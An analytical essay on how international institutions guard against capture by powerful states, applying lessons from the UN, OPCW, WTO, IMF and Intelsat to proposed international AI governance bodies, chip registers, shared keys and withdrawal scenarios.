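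Powerful states can also influence officials less visibly, through control over reappointment. In 1996 the United States vetoed a second term for the UN Secretary-General, Boutros Boutros-Ghali, whom the other fourteen Security Council members supported. An official who wants a second term therefore has reason not to displease powerful states. A single long term would remove that incentive, but a state could still block an independent-minded candidate from being appointed. In the current selection of a Secretary-General, the UN has published candidates' campaign funding and let all its members question them in public, according to Gaston, but the permanent members can still veto any candidate.

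Limits on how many staff may come from one country stop a member from filling the offices with its citizens. But nationality is a poor guide to loyalty, since a Canadian engineer may have spent a career at an American AI company. The OPCW also limits most of its staff to seven years' service, which brings in fresh expertise but means that many will soon need another job, perhaps with the government they have been inspecting. A state can also get around nationality limits by lending equipment or software, as the United States did with UNSCOM. At an AI body, strict quotas would also make hiring harder, because the people who know how to test frontier models come from very few countries.

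Funding is easier to protect, at least in formal rules. Under Article 17 of the UN Charter, the General Assembly sets each member's share of the budget, and members have a legal duty to pay. A member that falls two years behind can lose its vote in the Assembly. These assessed contributions give a donor less control than voluntary ones, which the donor can reserve for projects it likes or withdraw without breaking any rule.

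The UN's penalty for unpaid dues, the loss of a member's vote in the General Assembly, failed its first serious test. In the early 1960s France and the Soviet Union refused to pay for peacekeeping operations they opposed, although the International Court of Justice had advised in 1962 that these were expenses of the organisation. The United States demanded that the Soviet Union lose its vote. The Assembly held almost all of its 1964 session without formal votes to avoid a confrontation, and the United States gave up the demand in 1965. Large members still pay late, and the UN's recent shortage of cash has helped to force a restructuring.

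A financial reserve would delay the effect of a member stopping its payments to put pressure on the body. If that member owes 22% of the budget, as the United States did at the OPCW, a reserve equal to half a year's spending would cover the missing money for a little over two years. A lower cap on each member's share would make the reserve last longer, but other governments would have to pay more every year for protection they might never need.

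Courts have influenced the Security Council more than their formal powers would suggest. In 1999 the Council began freezing the assets of people it linked to the Taliban, and later al-Qaeda, without giving them a hearing. Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman on the list, sued in Europe. In 2008 the European Court of Justice struck down the European law that applied the freeze to him, because he had had no chance to answer the evidence. Although the court could not overrule the Council, it could make the Council's decision unenforceable in Europe. The Council created an ombudsperson to review such cases in 2009 and strengthened the office in 2011. Since then, the ombudsperson's recommendation to remove a name takes effect unless every member of the sanctions committee agrees to keep the name on the list or one of them refers the case to the Council.

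European courts had power over Kadi's assets in Europe, so a comparable AI case would need a court in a country where the body's decisions had effects. For example, an American company might go to an American court to challenge the sharing of its secrets, which would protect the company but could also weaken the inspectors.

Advisory opinions from the International Court of Justice are a weaker safeguard because they are not binding. In October 2025 the court found that Israel had to cooperate with the UN and allow relief supplies into the Palestinian territories, including through UNRWA. The UN General Assembly endorsed the opinion in December, but seven months later the Board of Peace ruled out any role for the agency in Gaza. JURIST proposes that the Assembly ask the court whether the Security Council may give such powers to a body like the Board. If the court said no, hesitant governments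 would have a reason to stay out of the next such body, but the Board would not have to obey the opinion.

### What keeps a powerful state inside

A state facing all these safeguards might decide that membership was not worth it. The founders of the UN took this danger seriously. The United States had never joined the UN's predecessor, the League of Nations, even though every member could block a decision. At the San Francisco conference in 1945, smaller countries objected to giving five states a veto. Tom Connally, an American senator, ripped up his copy of the Charter after telling them they could go home and say they had defeated the veto, but would also have to say they had torn up the Charter.

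The Security Council veto kept the great powers in the United Nations. They had cast 320 vetoes by the end of 2025, including 155 by the Soviet Union and Russia and 94 by the United States.

The WTO's founders made the opposite choice in 1995 and let no single member block its rulings. The United States won many cases and remained a member, but it disabled the court once it disliked the results. A tightly bound state may therefore stay and stop the rules from working, which can be harder for others to respond to than an open departure. Galbraith expects similar behaviour over the use of force, where the United States might intervene without a resolution rather than accept one that a single rival could end. It might, however, accept one that only a large majority of the Council could end.

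Weighted voting is one way to give a strong state more influence without a formal veto. It still gives a member a veto in practice if that member holds more than 1 − *t* of the votes, where *t* is the share needed for a decision. At the IMF, the most important decisions need 85%, so the United States can block them with about 17% of the votes.

Suppose the United States had 30% of the votes in an AI body, China 25% and all other members 45%. If decisions needed 60%, neither power could block one alone, and the two together could not pass one without help. The other members could side with one power against the other. That is the protection they want, but it also gives both powers a reason to refuse to join. If decisions needed 80%, each power could block one alone. Both would find that much easier to accept, but the body could not act against either of them.

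Escape clauses let a state suspend an obligation or leave a treaty under stated conditions, so it risks less by signing. Galbraith cites research by Laurence Helfer, who argues that such clauses bring in more members and can persuade them to accept stricter rules. But a state may use the clause when the rules matter most. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a country withdraw on three months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests. North Korea announced its withdrawal in January 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb in October 2006.

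A single AI training run could last as long as a three-month notice period for withdrawal. An AI treaty could instead require a year's notice, keep inspectors in place during that time, and oblige a departing state to return any chips or data it received as a member. A government could still ignore those terms, but it would then be openly breaking the treaty rather than lawfully leaving it, and the other members would have agreed in advance on what counted as a breach.

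## Proposals for an AI body that no single state could control

Researchers have designed international AI bodies with far more power than any government has yet offered one. To keep a single state from taking control, a design has to spread votes among the members and settle who inspects the leading state's laboratories. It also has to settle who holds the chips and the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run), and give the other members a way to respond if the leading state cheats or leaves. In most of the designs, researchers have planned the voting more carefully than the control of hardware.

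*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes four kinds of institution: a commission that reports on the science, an organisation that sets standards and perhaps checks compliance, a partnership that builds advanced AI and shares access to it, and a joint project for safety research. A state would gain most from controlling the standards organisation, which could hold back that state's rivals, or the partnership, which might own the strongest models. Ho and colleagues were unsure how a standards organisation could give states enough reason to join, and tentatively suggested shared access to advanced AI as an incentive.

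### Certifying countries instead of companies

An early design borrowed from aviation, shipping and the rules against money laundering. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, proposed an International AI Organization that would certify countries rather than companies:

1. The organisation works with national regulators and companies to write minimum safety standards.
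2. Each country licenses its own developers and data centres. The suggested rules cover models trained with more than 10²⁴ computing operations and data centres with more than 1,000 advanced chips.
3. The organisation checks whether the country's laws and regulators meet the standards.
4. Certified countries refuse to import products that rely on AI from uncertified countries, and refuse to export chips and other inputs to them.

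The board might reserve seats for the countries with the most advanced AI industries, as the IAEA's board does for the countries most advanced in nuclear technology. Other countries and independent experts would also have seats.

Under the proposal by Trager and colleagues, each government would regulate its own companies, and foreign inspectors would stay out of the leading laboratories. They wanted this because an international inspectorate might leak technical secrets to rivals. However, the international organisation would then learn about American laboratories mainly from American regulators. If the United States could pressure its own regulator, it would have little need to capture the organisation.

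Under the certification scheme that Trager and colleagues proposed, a country would have to write limits on trade with violators into its own law to stay certified. Governments that want to punish a violator usually have to agree to act, and each hopes the others will bear the cost. Under this scheme, they would instead have to agree in order to spare one. This works well against a small country that needs access to large markets, but badly against the largest market. Trager and colleagues accepted that the departure of a key state could set off a cascade that weakened or ended the arrangement.

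They also assumed that countries with advanced AI would soon combine licensing with liability for harm. The United States has since dropped even its requirement to report large training runs, and it still has no federal licensing system for an international body to certify.

### Inspectors with chips as their sanction

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes letting an international agency monitor companies and data centres directly. The agency would first compare companies' conduct with their published promises. It would then try remote monitoring that does not reveal what a chip is computing, and later send auditors to the largest data centres.

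A separate Secure Chips Agreement would help enforce the agency's findings. Its members would refuse to export large quantities of advanced chips to any country that the agency had not found compliant, much as the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty restricts exports of nuclear material. Belfield argues that chips suit export controls because they go out of date quickly, so a country could not rely on a stockpile for long. The supply chain is also narrower than for nuclear goods. Only one to three companies carry out many of the steps in making an AI chip, while each of the controlled nuclear goods has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

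Belfield expects the agency to include the United States and its allies but not China, because the two powers are rivals, China objects to export controls, and the allies fear Chinese espionage. That would make the agency easier to found but also easier for the United States to dominate. Most of the companies it inspected would be American, and the chip controls behind it began as American policy, so Chinese leaders would have little reason to treat its findings as neutral.

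Belfield also expected the export controls to last, because both American parties supported them. They have lasted, but the H200 sales to China showed that an American government may trade access to chips for money. An agency that cut off chip supplies as its sanction would be vulnerable to such decisions.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes that a network of national AI safety institutes share the inspections. Above a compute threshold, the institutes would audit models, security and company management, and they could pause development if the risk was unacceptable. Several institutes are harder for one state to control than a single secretariat. But each existing institute is an office of its own government, so a pause ordered by the network would stop an American company only if the American government enforced it.

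### A treaty run by two states

The most detailed of these texts is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit whose leaders think that superintelligence built with present methods would kill everyone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a level that several published models had already passed. It would also require every cluster with more computing power than sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, to be kept in a declared and monitored facility.

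The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council that decides by consensus. A technical body would do the daily work under a director-general, whom the Council would appoint for four years and could recall. In an emergency, the director-general could tighten a threshold immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it.

The draft protects fairly well against control by one state, because neither the United States nor China could use the Council alone. It protects much less well against one state blocking inspections. Inspectors from both countries would have to be present and give written approval before any training run above 10²² operations. But they could make a short-notice visit to a suspected secret site, called a challenge inspection, only if the Council agreed. The United States could therefore veto an inspection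 of a hidden data centre in Nevada, and China could veto one in Guizhou. This would give inspectors less power at secret sites, where a government is more likely to cheat, than at known ones.

Scher and colleagues would look for hidden sites using sources including satellites, intelligence services, interviews with researchers, and whistleblowers who are offered asylum. The technical body would also have to give both powers everything it learned, unfiltered. This would make it hard for either power to monopolise the information, but other members would see much less.

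Under the draft treaty, any member could take "Protective Actions", from cyber sabotage to air strikes, as a last resort against a state caught building superintelligence. It would not need the Council's permission, though the Council would review the action. Because the Council decides by consensus, either power could veto a finding that its own attack had been unnecessary. The draft bases these attacks on a contested right of pre-emptive self-defence. Members could promise not to retaliate against each other, but they could not waive a non-member's rights under the UN Charter.

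Other countries would have little say. A French company that wanted to train a medium-sized model would need the consent of both American and Chinese inspectors, and the two powers could amend the treaty without France's agreement.

### Building the strongest models together

Governments could avoid inspecting rival laboratories by replacing them with a shared one. Scholefield and colleagues review several such plans. Tolga Bilge would allow training runs above 10²³ operations only in a Joint AI Safety Laboratory and would ban all runs above 2.5 × 10²⁵. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil would reserve runs above 10²⁴ for a Multinational AGI Consortium, where AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people at almost all intellectual work. A single laboratory would need fewer inspectors, but a state that captured it would control the only permitted frontier models.

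Belfield proposes a partnership between the United States, its allies and the leading companies. Consensus or majority voting could bring deadlock or leave the United States outvoted, so Belfield thinks the American government would probably make the decisions after consulting its partners. The computers would be in the United States, protected by its security agencies. Allies would influence the project by objecting or by withdrawing their money, engineers and equipment.

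That influence would be greatest before the first successful model and much smaller afterwards. Britain and Canada gave research and scientists to the American atomic bomb project during the Second World War, and the United States then denied them access to the bomb.

Intelsat, which built the first global network of communications satellites, is a more encouraging model. In 2025, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill of the research group Forethought proposed it as a template for an AI body. Under Intelsat's temporary rules of 1964, members voted in proportion to their investment, and the American company Comsat held about 61% of the votes. Important decisions needed a share of the vote 12.5 percentage points larger than the largest member's, so Comsat could block any decision but needed partners to pass important ones.

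Permanent rules that took effect in 1973 tied each member's share to its use of the satellites and capped its vote at 40%. An important decision could pass with two-thirds of the weighted votes, from at least four members of the board, or with the support of all but three board members, whatever their weight. A member with 40% could therefore block most proposals alone, but it needed three allies to stop one that nearly everyone else wanted. As other countries used the network more, the American share fell well below the cap.

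The United States accepted limits on its control of Intelsat partly because a global satellite network needed ground stations in other countries. It also needs foreign suppliers for advanced chips, so the comparison with AI is plausible. However, the Soviet Union stayed out of Intelsat and founded a rival network in 1971. A member of an AI project might also hope to become militarily dominant by stealing a model, which no country could have done by copying a communications satellite. Intelsat also had nine years to move from temporary rules to permanent ones.

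### Deterrence without a deciding body

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang rely on deterrence between states instead of a deciding body. They argue that any state close to dominating the others through AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt. A rival might first spy on the project, then secretly corrupt its training runs, and finally attack its data centres or their power supply. Because each government knows this, they argue, it holds back. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", by analogy with nuclear deterrence, and suggest making it more stable by agreeing in advance how states would escalate and by building data centres far from cities.

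When each government acts alone, there is no international body for a state to capture or bypass. It has no votes to buy and no secretariat to infiltrate. The arrangement also needs no treaty, so it is open to governments that would never accept inspectors.

The weakness of this kind of deterrence is that governments would have to judge, from secret and incomplete information, when a rival had gone too far. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but AI research advances gradually, and the decisive step might look like ordinary progress until it is too late. A state might attack too early or miss a project spread across many sites. Only countries with strong intelligence services and cyber forces could deter anyone, so most of the world would depend on the restraint of two or three governments. Strikes can also leave inspectors knowing less about a program, as the bombing of Iran's nuclear sites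 did to the IAEA.

### Hardware that needs more than one state's consent

Several of these designs would be safer if a state could not use its chips or models without the agreement of others. The simplest step is a register in which each chip has an identity number and companies report every sale and transfer. Belfield thinks a basic register could start with reports from six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Five of them are American, so other governments would have to rely heavily on companies under American law unless inspectors could audit the records.

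A register can be wrong, so computers could also check where a chip is. A trusted computer sends the chip a coded question and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a round trip of ten milliseconds or less proves the chip is within 1,500 kilometres. In December 2025 Nvidia said it had built optional software that estimates a chip's location in a similar way. Location checks help against smuggling, but they do not show what the chip is computing.

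States can find large data centres with their own satellites and intelligence services. Scher and colleagues think a site with more than 100,000 H100-equivalent chips is hard to hide, and that intelligence services could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 and think those with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find.

The draft treaty sets its limit at sixteen chips because training with so few is slow. On the proposal's assumptions, sixteen H100s would need about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴. But better algorithms have cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by about two-thirds each year. If that continued for four years, the same chips could do in about nine days what now takes two years. The treaty therefore also bans research that makes training more efficient, though such research would be much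 harder to police than chips.

Chips could be designed not to begin a large training run until several governments had approved it with digital keys. If a run needs *m* of *n* keys, a state with *k* keys can start a run alone if *k* is at least *m*, and can block every run alone if *k* is greater than *n* − *m*. If the United States and China hold one key each and a run needs both, either can block it. If five states hold one key each and a run needs three, no state can start or block a run alone.

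To protect model weights, engineers could encrypt them and divide the key among several countries so that, for example, any three of five could decrypt the weights and any two would learn nothing. However, a computer has to decrypt the weights to run the model, and the country that hosts the computer might copy them then. The scheme therefore also needs hardware that prevents even the people who own the building from reading the decrypted weights.

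Splitting the data centres between countries would leave each member with part of the hardware, but it would also slow training. Belfield cites an experiment in which a small language model took 1.7 to 2.3 times as long to train when the work was spread across sites. And if one country hosted most of the sites, it could still connect them and continue without the other members.

Scher and colleagues mention two stronger mechanisms that they left out of their draft. With mutual kill switches, each power could permanently shut down the other's chips. With expiring licences, chips would stop unless several parties all kept renewing their permission. In a deadlock, an expiring licence would stop the chips, whereas a kill switch would leave them running until someone used it. An expiring licence is therefore safer against a state that breaks away, but it would be dangerous if hospitals and power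 grids depended on those chips and a rival refused to renew for unrelated reasons.

None of the stronger devices was ready when Scher and colleagues wrote in November 2025. They cited a 2024 estimate that locks that could withstand a capable state would take two to five years to develop, and they knew of no significant progress since. Weaker versions might take months. New chips would then have to replace the old ones, although engineers might adapt existing chips in one or two years if inspectors already knew where they were. Until then, the draft relies on people on site in data centres. States would also have to agree on who designs the locks, because the locks could contain hidden functions, a risk illustrated by UNSCOM's relay stations.

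### A world body as an instrument of domination

A body able to stop the strongest state could stop any other, so a state that captured it would hold a power that no state has today. Governments faced this fear in June 1946, when the United States proposed an international authority that would own or manage all dangerous nuclear work. No state could veto its punishments, and the United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working. The Soviet Union expected the authority to have a pro-American majority and feared that it would open Soviet industry to inspection while only the United States had the bomb. It demanded a ban on the bombs first, and the plan failed.

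The fear is at least as reasonable with AI. A body that tracked every advanced chip would know a great deal about each country's industry and armed forces. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, the Executive Council might even gain the ability to switch chips off remotely. If Brazil's or Indonesia's economy ran on AI, threatening to switch off its chips could work like a blockade. The draft also provides for tracking researchers and restricting what they may study, powers a repressive government could turn against its critics. The system's safeguards would have to survive every later change of government in the countries that ran it.

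Scher and colleagues accept that others could misuse these powers, but argue that the alternative is worse. If the race continues, they say, a company might build a superintelligence that it can control, leaving perhaps one to ten people in charge of the most powerful technology in history. They would limit the body through shared control, narrow powers and openness. Their argument is more persuasive to someone who expects such a system soon than to someone who expects several companies and countries to remain close together in the race. In the second case, the body would create a concentration of power that might not otherwise arise. Countries outside the Council would also gain little, because they would exchange the risk of domination by one power for joint supervision by two.

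The body would be less useful to a would-be ruler if it had the power to stop AI projects but not to run them. A state that captured an inspectorate could hold other countries back, but it would not gain a superintelligence, as it could by capturing a joint laboratory. Different people should choose the thresholds, carry out the inspections and hold the keys. If five governments held keys and separate inspectors decided when to ask for them, a state would have to win over both groups.

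Those divisions may also make the body slow to act against a real danger, because no state can use it easily. Belfield is willing to accept American leadership to get a project that works, and thinks the need to keep allies involved would make it safer than a purely national one. That may be true while the allies can still withdraw something the United States needs. If the United States no longer needed them, its own laws and voters would be the main restraints on its government.

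### What the leading state would gain

The Trump administration's objection is more practical. The United States has the strongest companies, so it would open the most valuable laboratories to inspection and give up the largest advantage. Under the common limit of 10²⁴ operations in MIRI's draft, the leader would lose its advantage in training larger models, while a follower would lose only the chance to catch up. Scher and colleagues admit that their plan "cedes the U.S. technological lead", might leak sensitive information and would impose costs on industry and financial markets.

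A government that shares this view can still regulate AI at home. It can test models itself, adapt its rules within months and answer to its own voters, while a treaty might lock in a threshold that engineers already consider obsolete. Some advocates would give private organisations a larger role. Dean Ball, who later helped to write the Trump administration's AI action plan, proposed in 2025 that governments license private bodies to audit developers, and that developers who met those bodies' standards gain protection from some lawsuits. These auditors could work in several countries without a treaty, and a developer unhappy with its auditor could switch to another.

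The main reply is that domestic rules do not bind foreign laboratories. If AI could cause a catastrophe across borders, American rules provide limited safety to a careful American company while a careless company abroad continues. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. That estimate supports an agreement, but it also explains why American officials dislike pausing first. It implies a shorter lead than President Trump has claimed, and a government with a short lead has more to gain from limits that bind its rival too.

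Private auditors have a similar limitation, because their certificates matter only where a government or a large customer rewards them. The companies they judge may also choose and pay them. Trager and colleagues considered the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), the private body that manages internet addresses, as a possible model. ICANN shows that a private body can work across rival countries. The American government supervised part of its work under a contract until 2016, when it let the contract expire. So a leading state can give up formal control of a global technical body, though the United States had much less to lose with ICANN than it would with frontier AI.

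Allies might also give the United States more reason to join. Belfield imagines the countries that supply the American chip industry building a joint project without the United States. Belfield calls this second-best, because the Asian allies depend on American protection against China. The project is more useful as a threat in negotiations than as a plan.

These replies seem strong enough to justify limited steps that place little burden on the leading country, such as incident reports, a chip register and tests of verification equipment. MIRI's own plan starts this way, with declarations and voluntary exchanges before any limits. On the evidence so far, the replies are not strong enough to persuade the United States to join a body that could stop its companies. US leaders would probably join only if they became much more afraid of the technology or much less sure of their lead.

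### When the largest holder of compute leaves

Suppose one of these designs is in force and the United States holds 60% of the world's AI chips. On 1 January, the United States announces that it will withdraw.

| Design | What the United States keeps | What the others keep |
|---|---|---|
| Certification of countries | Its laboratories, chips and regulators | Their own regulators, common standards and the option of trade limits |
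| Inspection agency and chip agreement | Its chips and the leading chip designers | Control over essential machines, factories and memory |
| US–China treaty | Its chips, unless it hands them over or disables them | A detailed register and a Council with one member |
| American-led joint project | The data centres and model weights | Any models already delivered to them |
| Joint project with divided keys and sites | The data centres on its soil | Their own data centres and keys |
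| Deterrence by sabotage | Everything | Whatever means of sabotage they have |

MIRI's draft has the strictest exit rules. To leave, the United States would have to give twelve months' notice and, during that time, either move its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment to places the Council had approved or make them permanently unusable. If it refused, it could veto any collective penalty, because it would still sit on the Council during those months. China could act alone under the clause on Protective Actions, but that would mean attacking a nuclear-armed state.

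If the chips stayed, the notice period would give little protection. If each chip ran as fast as Scher and colleagues assume for a group of sixteen, a data centre with 100,000 chips could complete a forbidden run of 10²⁴ operations in under three hours, and a run a hundred times larger in about twelve days. Real clusters lose some speed at that size, but not enough to change the conclusion. The other members would still have the latest register, updated every ninety days, so they would know roughly what the United States had and where. Expiring licences would give more protection, because the chips would stop working when the other keyholders refused to renew them, at least until American engineers found a way around the locks.

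Under the draft's wording, the departure would also reduce the Council, which decides by consensus, from two members to one. China alone could then appoint the director-general, approve inspections and decide whether to admit new Council members, even though the treaty was written so that neither power could control it.

Weighted voting has a milder form of the same problem. Suppose the United States has 40% of the votes in a joint project, a second power has 25% and everyone else has 35%, and decisions need two-thirds. The second power cannot block a decision alone. If the United States leaves, the second power's share rises to almost 42%, which is enough to block any decision. The founders could prevent this by giving departed members' votes to the smaller states and by requiring a minimum number of members for any decision.

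Under the certification design, American laboratories would continue as before, whether or not American regulators supervised them. Certified countries would have to cut off trade in AI products with the United States or change their own rules. Many would depend on American models and cloud services, so they would probably change the rules. The common standards might survive among them as voluntary guidance.

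Under Belfield's chip agreement, the other producers could refuse to supply the United States. The Netherlands would stop selling it lithography machines, and Taiwan would stop making the most advanced chips for it. Chips already in American data centres would be unaffected, but they would fall behind within a few years. The United States could retaliate with its own export controls or tariffs, or by casting doubt on its military protection. The allies would have to stay united for years to prevail, but the United States could start a forbidden training run within days.

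If the United States left an AI project that it led, the effect would mostly be that it stopped sharing with its partners. Dividing the keys and sites among the members would put the partners in a better position. If a run needed three of five keys and the United States held two, the partners holding the other three could keep using the jointly built models in their own data centres, while the United States could not open its encrypted copy without help. It could still train a new model with its own chips and with engineers who had gained experience on the shared one.
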